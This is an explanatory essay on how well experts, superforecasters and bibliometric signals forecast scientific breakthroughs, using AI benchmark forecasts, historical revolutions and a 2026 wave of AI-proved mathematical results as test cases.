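In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He knew that physicists transformed atoms by firing particles at them, and that nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and soon thought of a way around the problem, a chain reaction in which each transformed nucleus releases neutrons that transform others. The first nuclear reactor ran in December 1942.

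Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901, after their latest glider had performed badly, that people would not fly for fifty years. That winter they tested wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel and found much better ones, and in December 1903 they flew.

People retell these stories because the experts were wrong. Few remember the specialists who correctly said that something was a long way off. Experts have also famously predicted breakthroughs too early. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997. We can't tell from anecdotes like these how often experts are wrong, or whether their predictions are more often too early or too late.

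Rutherford's kind of reasoning does appear in modern surveys, though. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly forecasts about AI from several hundred specialists. In August and September 2025 it asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and only one had been solved. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many who gave low figures argued that the problems needed new concepts and that existing AI could not produce them. One mathematician pointed out that people can spend a whole career on such a problem without solving it. These obstacles were real, but identifying them doesn't show how soon somebody will overcome them.

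### Few precedents and a slippery definition

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains how to approach the same question. With only one problem solved, the base rate is very uncertain. Seven problems over 25 years make 175 problem-years, so one solution implies a rate of about 0.6% a year for each problem. At that rate, the chance that someone solves at least one of the six remaining problems within five years is about 16%. But Mayland points out that the problems are about 100 years old on average, much older than the prize. That makes 700 problem-years and lowers the five-year chance to about 4%, though neither figure accounts for AI.

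The definition of "solved" mattered even more. Mayland took it to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute had accepted the solution, which its rules do not allow until two years after publication. He therefore gave only a 2% chance by 2027, but 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, according to the writer Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Two months later, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) listed further AI-assisted results on the equations of fluid flow and the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Under the two-year rule, none of these results can count by the end of 2027. Mayland's 2% forecast is therefore likely to get an almost perfect Brier score, even though the breakthrough came well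 before the deadline. Anyone who took the 2% as the chance of the breakthrough itself would have been badly misled.

Other questions about the same achievement set different conditions. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, the median date given by its 17 forecasters was December 2035. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), on the same site, asks only whether AI will be responsible for the next solution. In November 2025, 230 forecasters put the chance at 38%. A reader who doesn't check the conditions could easily take these for forecasts of the same event.

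### How forecasts of AI have scored

In mid-2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to forecast scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for strong school students. When MATH launched that January, the best model scored about 7%. The superforecasters in the contest expected about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress, but the actual score was 50%.

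A larger test began in 2022, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
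|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' figures about one in 500. They were not independent, because one unexpected speed-up in AI could have caused all of them, so the results are closer to one big miss than to four separate ones. Both groups still missed, but the specialists did better than the superforecasters on every row.

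The forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Specialists expected plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the plants removed 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals on average did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend. These results count less against the forecasters than they seem to, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and assuming no change is hard to beat on such questions. But that rule can never warn of a breakthrough.

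Discussion did not always help. According to a reader's comment on the Planned Obsolescence article, the tournament's specialists began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2030, then lowered them after the two groups talked. They had moved towards the group that forecast the AI benchmarks less accurately. Delphi's feedback carries the same risk, although a Delphi study would at least have hidden who was a superforecaster.

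One-year forecasts for 2025 look much better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly followers of a website about AI progress, forecast scores for the end of that year:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
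| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts outside the benchmarks were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies was $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. The median respondent also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

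In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but models reached 94% by September 2026. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for such a solution was about 2054.

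People also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. Carlini (2025) asked readers 30 questions about AI and had them give ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answers. One question was what share of human competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Readers could have been safe by answering "between 0% and 100%", but most gave narrow ranges. The readers' ranges overlapped so little that, whatever the answer, at most half of them could contain it. If the readers were well calibrated, about 90% of the ranges should contain it. Carlini could therefore show, years before the outcome was known, that the readers were overconfident.

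### Why good one-year forecasts and large misses can both occur

Small errors about the rate of progress compound over time. If a quantity triples every year and a forecaster expects it to double, the one-year forecast will be two-thirds of the true value and the five-year forecast 13%. A longer forecast also leaves more time for a new method to make it wrong. If there is a 20% chance of an important new method each year, the chance that none appears is 80% over one year but 33% over five.

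The length of the forecast is only part of the explanation, since the 2021 MATH forecast covered only a year and still missed badly. The survey for 2025 also benefited from still being open when OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024. Later respondents gave much higher figures, so the good overall median came partly from people who had already seen the jump.

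Forecasts of FrontierMath scores also depend heavily on how a forecaster interprets a recent jump. When a score follows an S-shaped curve, its odds (successes divided by failures) grow by the same factor each year. The score rose from 24% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later, which multiplied the odds by about 2.2. Extending that growth gives 55% for September 2026. A forecaster who instead started from the 2% before o3 would calculate that the odds had multiplied by about 34 in roughly a year, and would forecast about 90%. The true figure was 94%. The better forecast treated the jump as part of a new, faster trend, though with so few data points it could easily have been wrong. Todd attributes his early misses to a similar uncertainty. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

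Forecasters may therefore do best in the period after one jump and before the next. Steinhardt's record fits this pattern. After the surprise of 2022, he made new forecasts for MATH and MMLU in July 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his ranges. A few episodes with different groups are not enough to establish the pattern. If it is real, though, a panel's recent success is weak evidence that it will foresee the next change of method.

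Differences between the groups also matter. Half the respondents to the 2025 survey expected AI to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, so fast progress may have seemed more plausible to them than to most specialists. Within the group, however, those who expected such AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view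 of the future. The word "occupation" may have made them think of the particular jobs that seem hardest to automate.

A survey's headline date also depends on how the question is asked. Researchers can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the probability that it will happen within a certain number of years. In the AI Impacts surveys, the second form produced later dates.

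Analysts then have to combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst fits a curve to each person's answers, then merges the curves, and has to choose how to do both. For example, if three people give probabilities of 5%, 10% and 60% for the next decade, the median is 10% but the mean is 25%.

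Even professionals can misreport what experts were asked. LEAP asked its members to predict what share of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of the state of AI when asked in 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose the "rapid" scenario. According to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report first presented this figure as the probability that the scenario would happen, then changed the wording after critics objected. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario while thinking it had almost no chance of being right.

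### What to ask experts for

A probability for each year is more useful than a single date because it makes it easy to see, and to argue about, how much the experts think AI will change. LEAP's medians of 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 imply that if AI has not succeeded by the end of 2030, it has an even chance of doing so over the next ten years, or about 7% a year. If the prize's first 25 years are a guide, the chance of anyone solving one of the six remaining problems in a given year is about half that.

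Low probabilities can still justify action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. One miss of this kind proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But if an ability could cause $50 million of harm, spending $1 million to prevent that harm is worthwhile at any probability above 2%. If forecasters have repeatedly been too low on similar questions, there is also a good case for raising their estimates before using them.

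Experts can give more notice if they say in advance what would change their minds. Suppose a panel expects a 40% chance of a breakthrough within a year if a model passes a certain test by June, and an 8% chance if none does. If the panel thinks there is a 30% chance that a model will pass, its overall forecast is:

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 8% ≈ 18%

In June the forecast rises to 40% or falls to 8%, without a new survey. A milestone map can suggest which tests to use. Organisers can also score the condition and the final forecast separately, to find out whether the panel was wrong about how soon the test would be passed or about what passing it meant.

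Alexander cautions that such a forecast does not show that the condition causes the result, because something else may cause both. The forecast can still serve as a warning, just as a falling barometer warns of storms without causing them. But a government that wanted to delay the breakthrough by restricting work on the test would need the link to be causal.

AI forecasters could make it practical to ask thousands of conditional questions. They already match or nearly match the best people on ordinary questions. In Metaculus's contest for summer 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). But Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a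 year earlier. AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate progress in AI, as people have, so adding them to a panel may not correct the panel's main error.

Disagreement among experts can be informative too. In LEAP's survey, the most optimistic quarter put the chance of AI helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030 at 50% or more, while the most pessimistic quarter put it at 10% or less. The median of 20% does not show this split, but the written explanations help explain it. Optimists often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Pessimists mostly did not mention the statement or dismissed it as company talk. For Mayland, the statement was the biggest single influence on the forecast.

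An organiser who sees such a split can ask whether the pessimists had heard the news. If they hadn't, a second Delphi round might change their answers. If they had, the disagreement was about how far to trust the company, and outsiders could look for evidence on that. But an optimistic minority alone does not justify an alarm, because most proposed breakthroughs probably have one. To learn how often such splits are false alarms, organisers would have to record them for many possible breakthroughs, including those that never come.

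## What preceded past scientific revolutions

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn set out the best-known theory of how sciences change, in which disagreement among experts is central. He argued that scientists normally share a basic theory and a set of methods, which he called a paradigm, and use them to solve puzzles. Some results, called anomalies, do not fit. If an important anomaly goes unexplained for long enough, specialists lose confidence in the theory and the field enters a crisis. They propose rival theories, and eventually one of them replaces the old theory.

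Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions implies a way to forecast them, though he did not offer it as one. A forecaster using it would expect a revolution in a field that has anomalies, doubt and rival theories. Anomalies alone are not a warning, because Kuhn held that every theory always has some. He thought a crisis could also end without a revolution, if scientists solved the problem with the old theory or left it for a later generation. In 1969 he added that a crisis usually comes before a revolution but does not have to. His theory gives no probability or date for a revolution, so a forecaster would have to get both from past cases.

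### Quantum theory, moving continents and the Moon

Quantum theory before 1925 fits Kuhn's account well. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained the light that hydrogen emits by assuming that its electron could occupy only certain orbits. The same approach failed for helium, which has one more electron, and it could not properly explain how a magnetic field splits many spectral lines. In 1924 Bohr and two colleagues even proposed that energy is conserved only on average, which experiments soon refuted. In May 1925 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote that he wished he were a film comedian and had never heard of physics. Werner Heisenberg worked out the first version of modern quantum mechanics that summer, and Erwin Schrödinger published another early the next year.

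The signs came in the expected order but with very different lead times. Physicists had known about the unexplained magnetic splitting since the late 1890s, more than 25 years before the revolution, but open doubt began only about three years before it. A forecaster would also have heard different views from different groups. The historian Suman Seth has argued that Arnold Sommerfeld's group in Munich, which concentrated on solving particular problems, felt much less of a crisis than Bohr's circle did. Hindsight also affects this evidence, since Pauli's letter is famous partly because a revolution followed.

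Geologists accepted that continents move without much of a crisis beforehand. Alfred Wegener proposed the idea in 1912, but most geologists rejected it, especially in the United States, and were still working productively without it in the 1950s. Then ships towing magnetic sensors found stripes of alternating magnetism on the ocean floor. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained the stripes as a record of new sea floor spreading outwards while the Earth's magnetic field reversed from time to time. Clearer measurements persuaded many specialists in 1966, and plate tectonics was the standard theory within a few years. A survey of geologists' confidence would probably have given little warning. A more useful sign was that oceanographers were mapping most of the Earth's surface for the first time.

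An anomaly, serious doubt and a rival theory can all appear without a revolution following, as happened with the Moon's orbit. The orbit slowly rotates, and for about 60 years after Newton published his law of gravity in 1687, the law seemed to account for only half of this rotation. In the 1740s Clairaut, Euler and d'Alembert, three of the best mathematicians in Europe, all calculated the same wrong value, and Clairaut proposed adding a term to the law. In 1749 he carried his calculation further and found that Newton's original law gave the right answer.

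Two later anomalies show how hard it is to tell such cases apart. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit rotated slightly faster than predicted, and again suggested unseen matter. A forecaster at the time had no good reason to treat Mercury differently from Uranus, but nobody found the matter, and in 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity explained the discrepancy.

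### Testing theories of change on more cases

A few striking examples can support almost any theory of scientific change. Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan thought that earlier writers had often used history as illustration more than as evidence, as Perry (2022) explains in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*. So in *Scrutinizing Science* (1988), they broke the theories of Kuhn and others into separate claims in neutral language, and historians compared these claims with episodes such as Galileo's support for Copernicus and Newton's rejection of a mechanical aether.

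The case studies supported the claim that large, lasting theories guide work in the physical sciences. They did not support the claims that scientists treat anomalies as insignificant or that successful predictions of new facts are especially important. Anomalies seem to matter, but if scientists take them seriously even in ordinary times, visible worry about one is weaker evidence that a revolution is approaching.

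Perry notes that all the cases came from the physical sciences and that only one author examined each. Critics also objected that the separate claims were too loosely linked to the original theories for the results to count for or against them. Forecasters also cannot use the cases to estimate how often anomalies lead to revolutions, because the historians examined how scientists behaved in selected episodes and did not follow a list of anomalies to see how many led to one.

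### Separate groups joining into one network

Publication records offer a way to study many fields with the same measure. In 2009 Luís Bettencourt, David Kaiser and Jasleen Kaur traced eight fields from their beginnings, linking any two people who had written a paper together. In nearly every field, the number of links grew faster than the number of authors:

number of links = constant × (number of authors)^α

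For string theory and nanotechnology, α is 1.36. Doubling the number of authors multiplies the links by about 2.6, so the average author has 28% more links. As this average rises, small separate groups join into one large cluster containing most of the field's authors. The exception was cold fusion, the 1989 claim of room-temperature nuclear fusion that other laboratories could not confirm. Its α was about 1, so its network did not become denser as it grew.

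*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) is a rare study that identifies both an order parameter and a control parameter for a science. The order parameter is the share of authors in the largest cluster of collaborators, and the control parameter is the average number of links per author. Across nine fields, the two quantities followed roughly the same mathematical pattern near the transition. But the transition is a change in who works with whom, and the field's understanding may change earlier, later or not at all.

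The critical value also differs between fields, ranging from 1.65 links per author in research on cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, to 4.01 in research on carbon nanotubes. The number of authors at the transition ranged from 18 to 6,285. A forecaster could not have known in advance what level to watch for.

The transition can also come after the important idea. Alan Guth published the theory of cosmic inflation in 1981, and a community then formed around it. String theorists went through the transition too, although no experiment has confirmed their theory. The transition seems to show that researchers have found shared problems and methods, which they can do whether or not the theory is true.

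*Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) reports the same change in many fields, which the researchers identified by grouping more than 189,000 articles by their wording. But *Scale-free identity* (2024) describes three fields, including web science, that grew denser without forming a dominant cluster. Some apparent transitions may also come from the data. *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations* notes that if a database starts late, an existing cluster will seem to grow as old collaborators publish together again.

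### Surprising combinations

In *Towards an Explanatory and Computational Theory of Scientific Discovery*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2009) proposed that many transformative discoveries come from connecting areas of knowledge that had little contact. Later citation data give this some support. *The boundary-spanning mechanisms of Nobel Prize winning papers* cites a finding that papers were about twice as likely to be highly cited if they added highly novel combinations of earlier work to a conventional base.

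In a 2023 study of tens of millions of papers and patents, Feng Shi and James Evans trained a model to predict which topics would appear together and which journals researchers would cite together. They scored each new paper by how improbable its combinations were according to the model. Papers with more improbable combinations were more likely to be among the 10% most cited. These papers came most often from researchers who published a solution for readers in a distant field.

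Surprising combinations of concepts are a problem for forecasters, because a combination counts as surprising only if the model did not expect it. Models are very good at predicting other combinations. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) mapped concepts in quantum computing and three other areas, linking two concepts if enough papers in a year mentioned both. It predicted which pairs would be linked one to five years later with an AUC between 0.954 and 0.967, where guessing would score 0.5.

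The model relied heavily on how many neighbours two concepts already shared, so it favoured links inside tightly connected parts of the map, many of which specialists could probably have guessed. Despite the title, Maillart and colleagues say they forecast links, not breakthroughs judged by their impact. They have not yet tested how often a predicted link leads to anything important. A simulation by Ai2, a research institute, has a related weakness. It predicted 12 months of AI research in detail, but the simulated papers were systematically less diverse than the real ones.

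### Simultaneous discoveries and sleeping papers

When several people independently make the same discovery, the necessary ideas and tools were presumably already available. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such inventions and discoveries in 1922. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 and argued that they are the normal pattern in science. For example, Lawrence Morley independently explained the magnetic stripes in the same way as Vine and Matthews, but two journals rejected his paper in 1963.

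Chance could produce a similar record. Merton's cases included 179 discoveries made twice, 51 made three times and 17 made four times. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out that these counts are close to what chance would produce if each possible discovery had one successful finder on average and the finders worked independently. For every 179 double discoveries, there would then be about 60 triple and 15 quadruple ones. Under the same assumptions, about 37% of possible discoveries would have no finder, so a discovery can be within reach without being inevitable.

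A double discovery is visible only after it has happened. To use double discoveries as a warning, a forecaster would have to count the groups close to the same result, which is hard because researchers rarely publish unfinished attempts.

Some important ideas are already in print but attract little attention. In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues looked for these "sleeping beauties" among 22 million papers. To score a paper, they draw a straight line from its citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year. For each year in between, they take the gap between the line and the actual citations and divide it by the actual citations (or by 1 if there are none), then add up the results. A paper with no citations for ten years and then ten in its peak year scores 45, while a paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0.

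Ke and colleagues found that long delays before a paper was widely cited were not rare, and that researchers in a different field often rediscovered the paper. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on what physicists now call quantum entanglement scored high on their measure of delayed recognition. A forecaster who followed citations would have ignored that paper for decades. Forecasters can't use the score to predict a late rise in citations, because nobody can calculate it until the citations have peaked.

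### The disruption index

The disruption index is meant to show whether a paper replaced the work it built on. It sorts later papers, usually those from the next five years, into three groups: F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. The index is:

disruption index = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

If F is 60, B is 20 and R is 120, the index is 40 ÷ 200, or 0.2. The index ranges from −1 to 1. In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported that the average index had fallen for decades. Many readers took this to mean that scientific revolutions were becoming rarer.

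Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline largely to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. The original study's chart omitted 972,161 papers that scored 1 because of a bug in the plotting software, but the averages still included them. Holst and colleagues checked a random sample of papers that scored 1 and had no listed references, and found that 93% did have references in the original document. Such errors became less common over time, which pulled the average down. Without the papers that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

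Some decline in disruptiveness may well be real, but its size is still disputed. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the research, describes a reply in which Park and colleagues used their critics' data and statistical model and still found a significant decline, as large as the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. The inventory also covers a study by Petersen and colleagues that found only noise between 1995 and 2015, but it objects that the steepest fall had come earlier. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that changes in how researchers cite one another distort the index.

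Average disruptiveness can fall because researchers publish many more ordinary papers, so even a large decline would not show that revolutions had become rarer. According to an entry on the 2023 study that appears with *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), the absolute number of highly disruptive works stayed stable.

The disruption index can also miss simultaneous discoveries, as Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) show in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. Suppose two papers report the same discovery, and every later paper cites both and nothing older. Each scores 1. But if one of them also cites the other, every later paper cites both it and one of its references, so its score drops to −1. Kim and colleagues built a measure from the whole citation network that avoids this problem. A rise of ten percentile points on their measure was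 associated with 1.34 times the odds of being a Nobel-winning paper, while the disruption index had no significant relationship with winning. Both measures use later citations, so they help identify past revolutions but not predict new ones.

### Predictions from data available at the time

Some recent studies come much closer to forecasting. Davis, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research*, report a signal that appears up to 12 years before a breakthrough. They sorted 17.2 million papers into topics based on which papers other researchers cited together. According to Townson (2026), in *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?*, they repeated the sorting for each year from 1981 to 2017, using only papers that existed by that year. This prevents later papers from influencing an earlier forecast.

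Willis, who co-authored the study, describes the test in *Making Our Own Luck*. The team chose 21 breakthroughs that had won major prizes and found that their topics had earlier shown bursts of new papers, papers moving in from other topics, and unusually influential work. They then searched roughly 50,000 topics for the same pattern in the years 1994 to 1997. They found it in 18, and judged that 17 of these led to a breakthrough. The exception was the research behind the painkillers Vioxx and Celebrex. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx after researchers linked it to serious heart problems.

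Seventeen out of 18 is an impressive result for events this rare, but it partly depends on what counts as a breakthrough. The team counted questionnaires that measure the quality of life of people with HIV, although they found no significant award for the work. They also judged the outcomes themselves, many years later. A stricter definition, or judges who did not know which topics had the signal, might have given a lower figure.

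The signal can also come after the discovery. In 1994 Jeffrey Friedman's group identified the gene for leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, and three papers described the hormone's effects in 1995. The signal appeared in the data for 1996, two years after the gene was identified and 14 years before Friedman shared a Lasker Award, a major medical prize. Willis puts the average lead before a discovery at five years, so leptin may be unusual. But Willis's explanation is that scientists rush towards "a foundational advance, or something like it", which would mean the method mainly detects that specialists have already seen something important.

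Arabi and Hutchins (2026), in *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research*, used a similar method to predict which research topics would produce approved drugs. About 80% of 99 approved drugs had a signal before approval, and 65% had one at least eight years before. On a sample with equal numbers of successful and other topics, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted successes that are correct with the share of actual successes the model finds, was 0.84 out of 1. Successful topics are much rarer in the full literature, so a smaller share of the predicted successes would be correct there.

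Arabi and Hutchins also checked 21 drugs that had looked promising but failed in large trials. Thirteen of these (62%) had given the signal, compared with 81 of the 99 approved drugs (82%), and the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that the signal marks a promising line of research, not a drug that will succeed. Iniparib, for example, failed, but other drugs in its class later succeeded. The signal is therefore useful to someone deciding what to fund, but it cannot distinguish a real advance from a drug that looks promising and then fails.

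### What a fair test needs

High scores in this field can measure different things. In 2021 Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts ‘seminal’ research* reported that a machine-learning system had picked out 19 of 20 major breakthroughs in biotechnology from the previous 40 years. That is the share of known breakthroughs that the system flagged, and a system that flagged every paper would have scored 20 out of 20. The 17 out of 18 from Davis and colleagues is the share of alarms that were right, so it does not count any breakthroughs that came without an alarm.

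A fair test needs both, along with the fields where nothing happened. Suppose that researchers pick 1,000 fields at random from the literature of 2010, record which ones have the sign, and check all of them in 2020:

| | Breakthrough by 2020 | No breakthrough by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in 2010 | 6 | 34 |
| No sign in 2010 | 4 | 956 |

Someone who studies only the known breakthroughs sees just the first column of the table, where the sign came before 60% of them. Following up only the alarms gives the first row, and 15% of those alarms were right. The whole table also gives the false-alarm rate, 34 out of 990 or about 3.4%, and the chance of a breakthrough in a field without the sign, which was only 0.4%.

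The sample must also keep the proportions found in the full literature, or the researchers must correct for the difference. *Measuring novelty in science with word embedding* tested a novelty score on 2,000 papers, about half of them from the most-cited 1%. This is a sensible way to test whether novelty is associated with citations, but an alarm would look far more reliable in such a sample than in the full literature.

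Researchers should set the warning rule, the final date and the definition of a breakthrough before they look at the outcomes. The definition is the hardest part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* treats it as an open question which later developments, if any, were revolutionary. One solution is to have specialists judge whether each field had a breakthrough without knowing whether it had shown the warning sign. The same design would work for testing Kuhn's theory. Researchers could ask specialists in several hundred fields about anomalies, confidence and rival theories, then return 20 years later and count the revolutions in all of them.

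Forecasts about the future are the strongest test, because nobody can fit a rule to results that don't exist yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) now scans more than 35 million publications for topics it expects to produce a breakthrough within two to 12 years. Others could score these forecasts if they also followed topics the NIH had not picked. The full results of a forecast made in 2026 would not be known until 2038.

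Willis proposes an experiment that could start sooner. It would take about 30 biomedical topics that showed the signal between 2018 and 2023, strongly fund a random half, and compare the two halves after five and ten years. This would show whether money speeds up breakthroughs, and the half without the added funding would show how often topics with the signal succeed on their own. Adding a group of topics without the signal would also test the forecast. That test would ideally run before funders start to rely on the signal, because researchers who know that a burst of new papers attracts money will have a reason to produce one.

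## The 2026 surge in AI mathematics as a test case

During 2026, AI went from solving minor mathematical problems that few people had worked on to proving the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in the subject. People had published success rates, bets and forecasts before the surge began, so mathematics is a good test of the forecasting methods.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

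In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Few mathematicians had expected this so soon, according to Quanta Magazine. But Olympiad problems have known answers, so the result did not necessarily mean that AI could do research.

Many of the early research results concerned problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left thousands of them, varying widely in difficulty. Scientific American reports that, from October 2025, AI tools helped move about 100 problems from open to solved within a few months on the online list kept by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, mostly by finding solutions in the existing literature. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how easy it was to mistake an old solution for a new one. On Christmas morning, a student,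 Kevin Barreto, announced that he and a friend, Liam Price, had used AI to solve a problem that no human had solved. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. By 4 January 2026, the pair had a solution to another, Problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

On 20 May OpenAI announced a much more important result, a disproof of a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof had come close.

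On 19 July Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture says that a map defined by polynomials can be reversed if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that the new map's determinant is always −2, yet the map sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed.

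OpenAI followed on 1 August with ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October, after a September result on the equations of fluid flow, the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One of them concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on the centre line of a strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a sliver at the edges. The new proof excluded them from a quarter of the strip, an eighth on each side (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). On 20 November Alpöge, working with Anthropic's internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis.

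To measure the surge, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record was four in a year. At the pace before the surge, 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years, so this is a discontinuity of at least 33 years, which is "moderate" on the AI Impacts scale. A forecast from the base rate for conjectures would have been even further off. At a 0.6% chance of a solution each year, one would expect about 0.3 solutions in six months from 100 open conjectures.

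A ranking by mentions could exaggerate the surge. If it includes papers from late 2026, for example, excitement about an AI proof could push a problem up the list. But the October release gives similar evidence, since Leech and colleagues count 90 of its problems on an AI-made list of the 500 most important.

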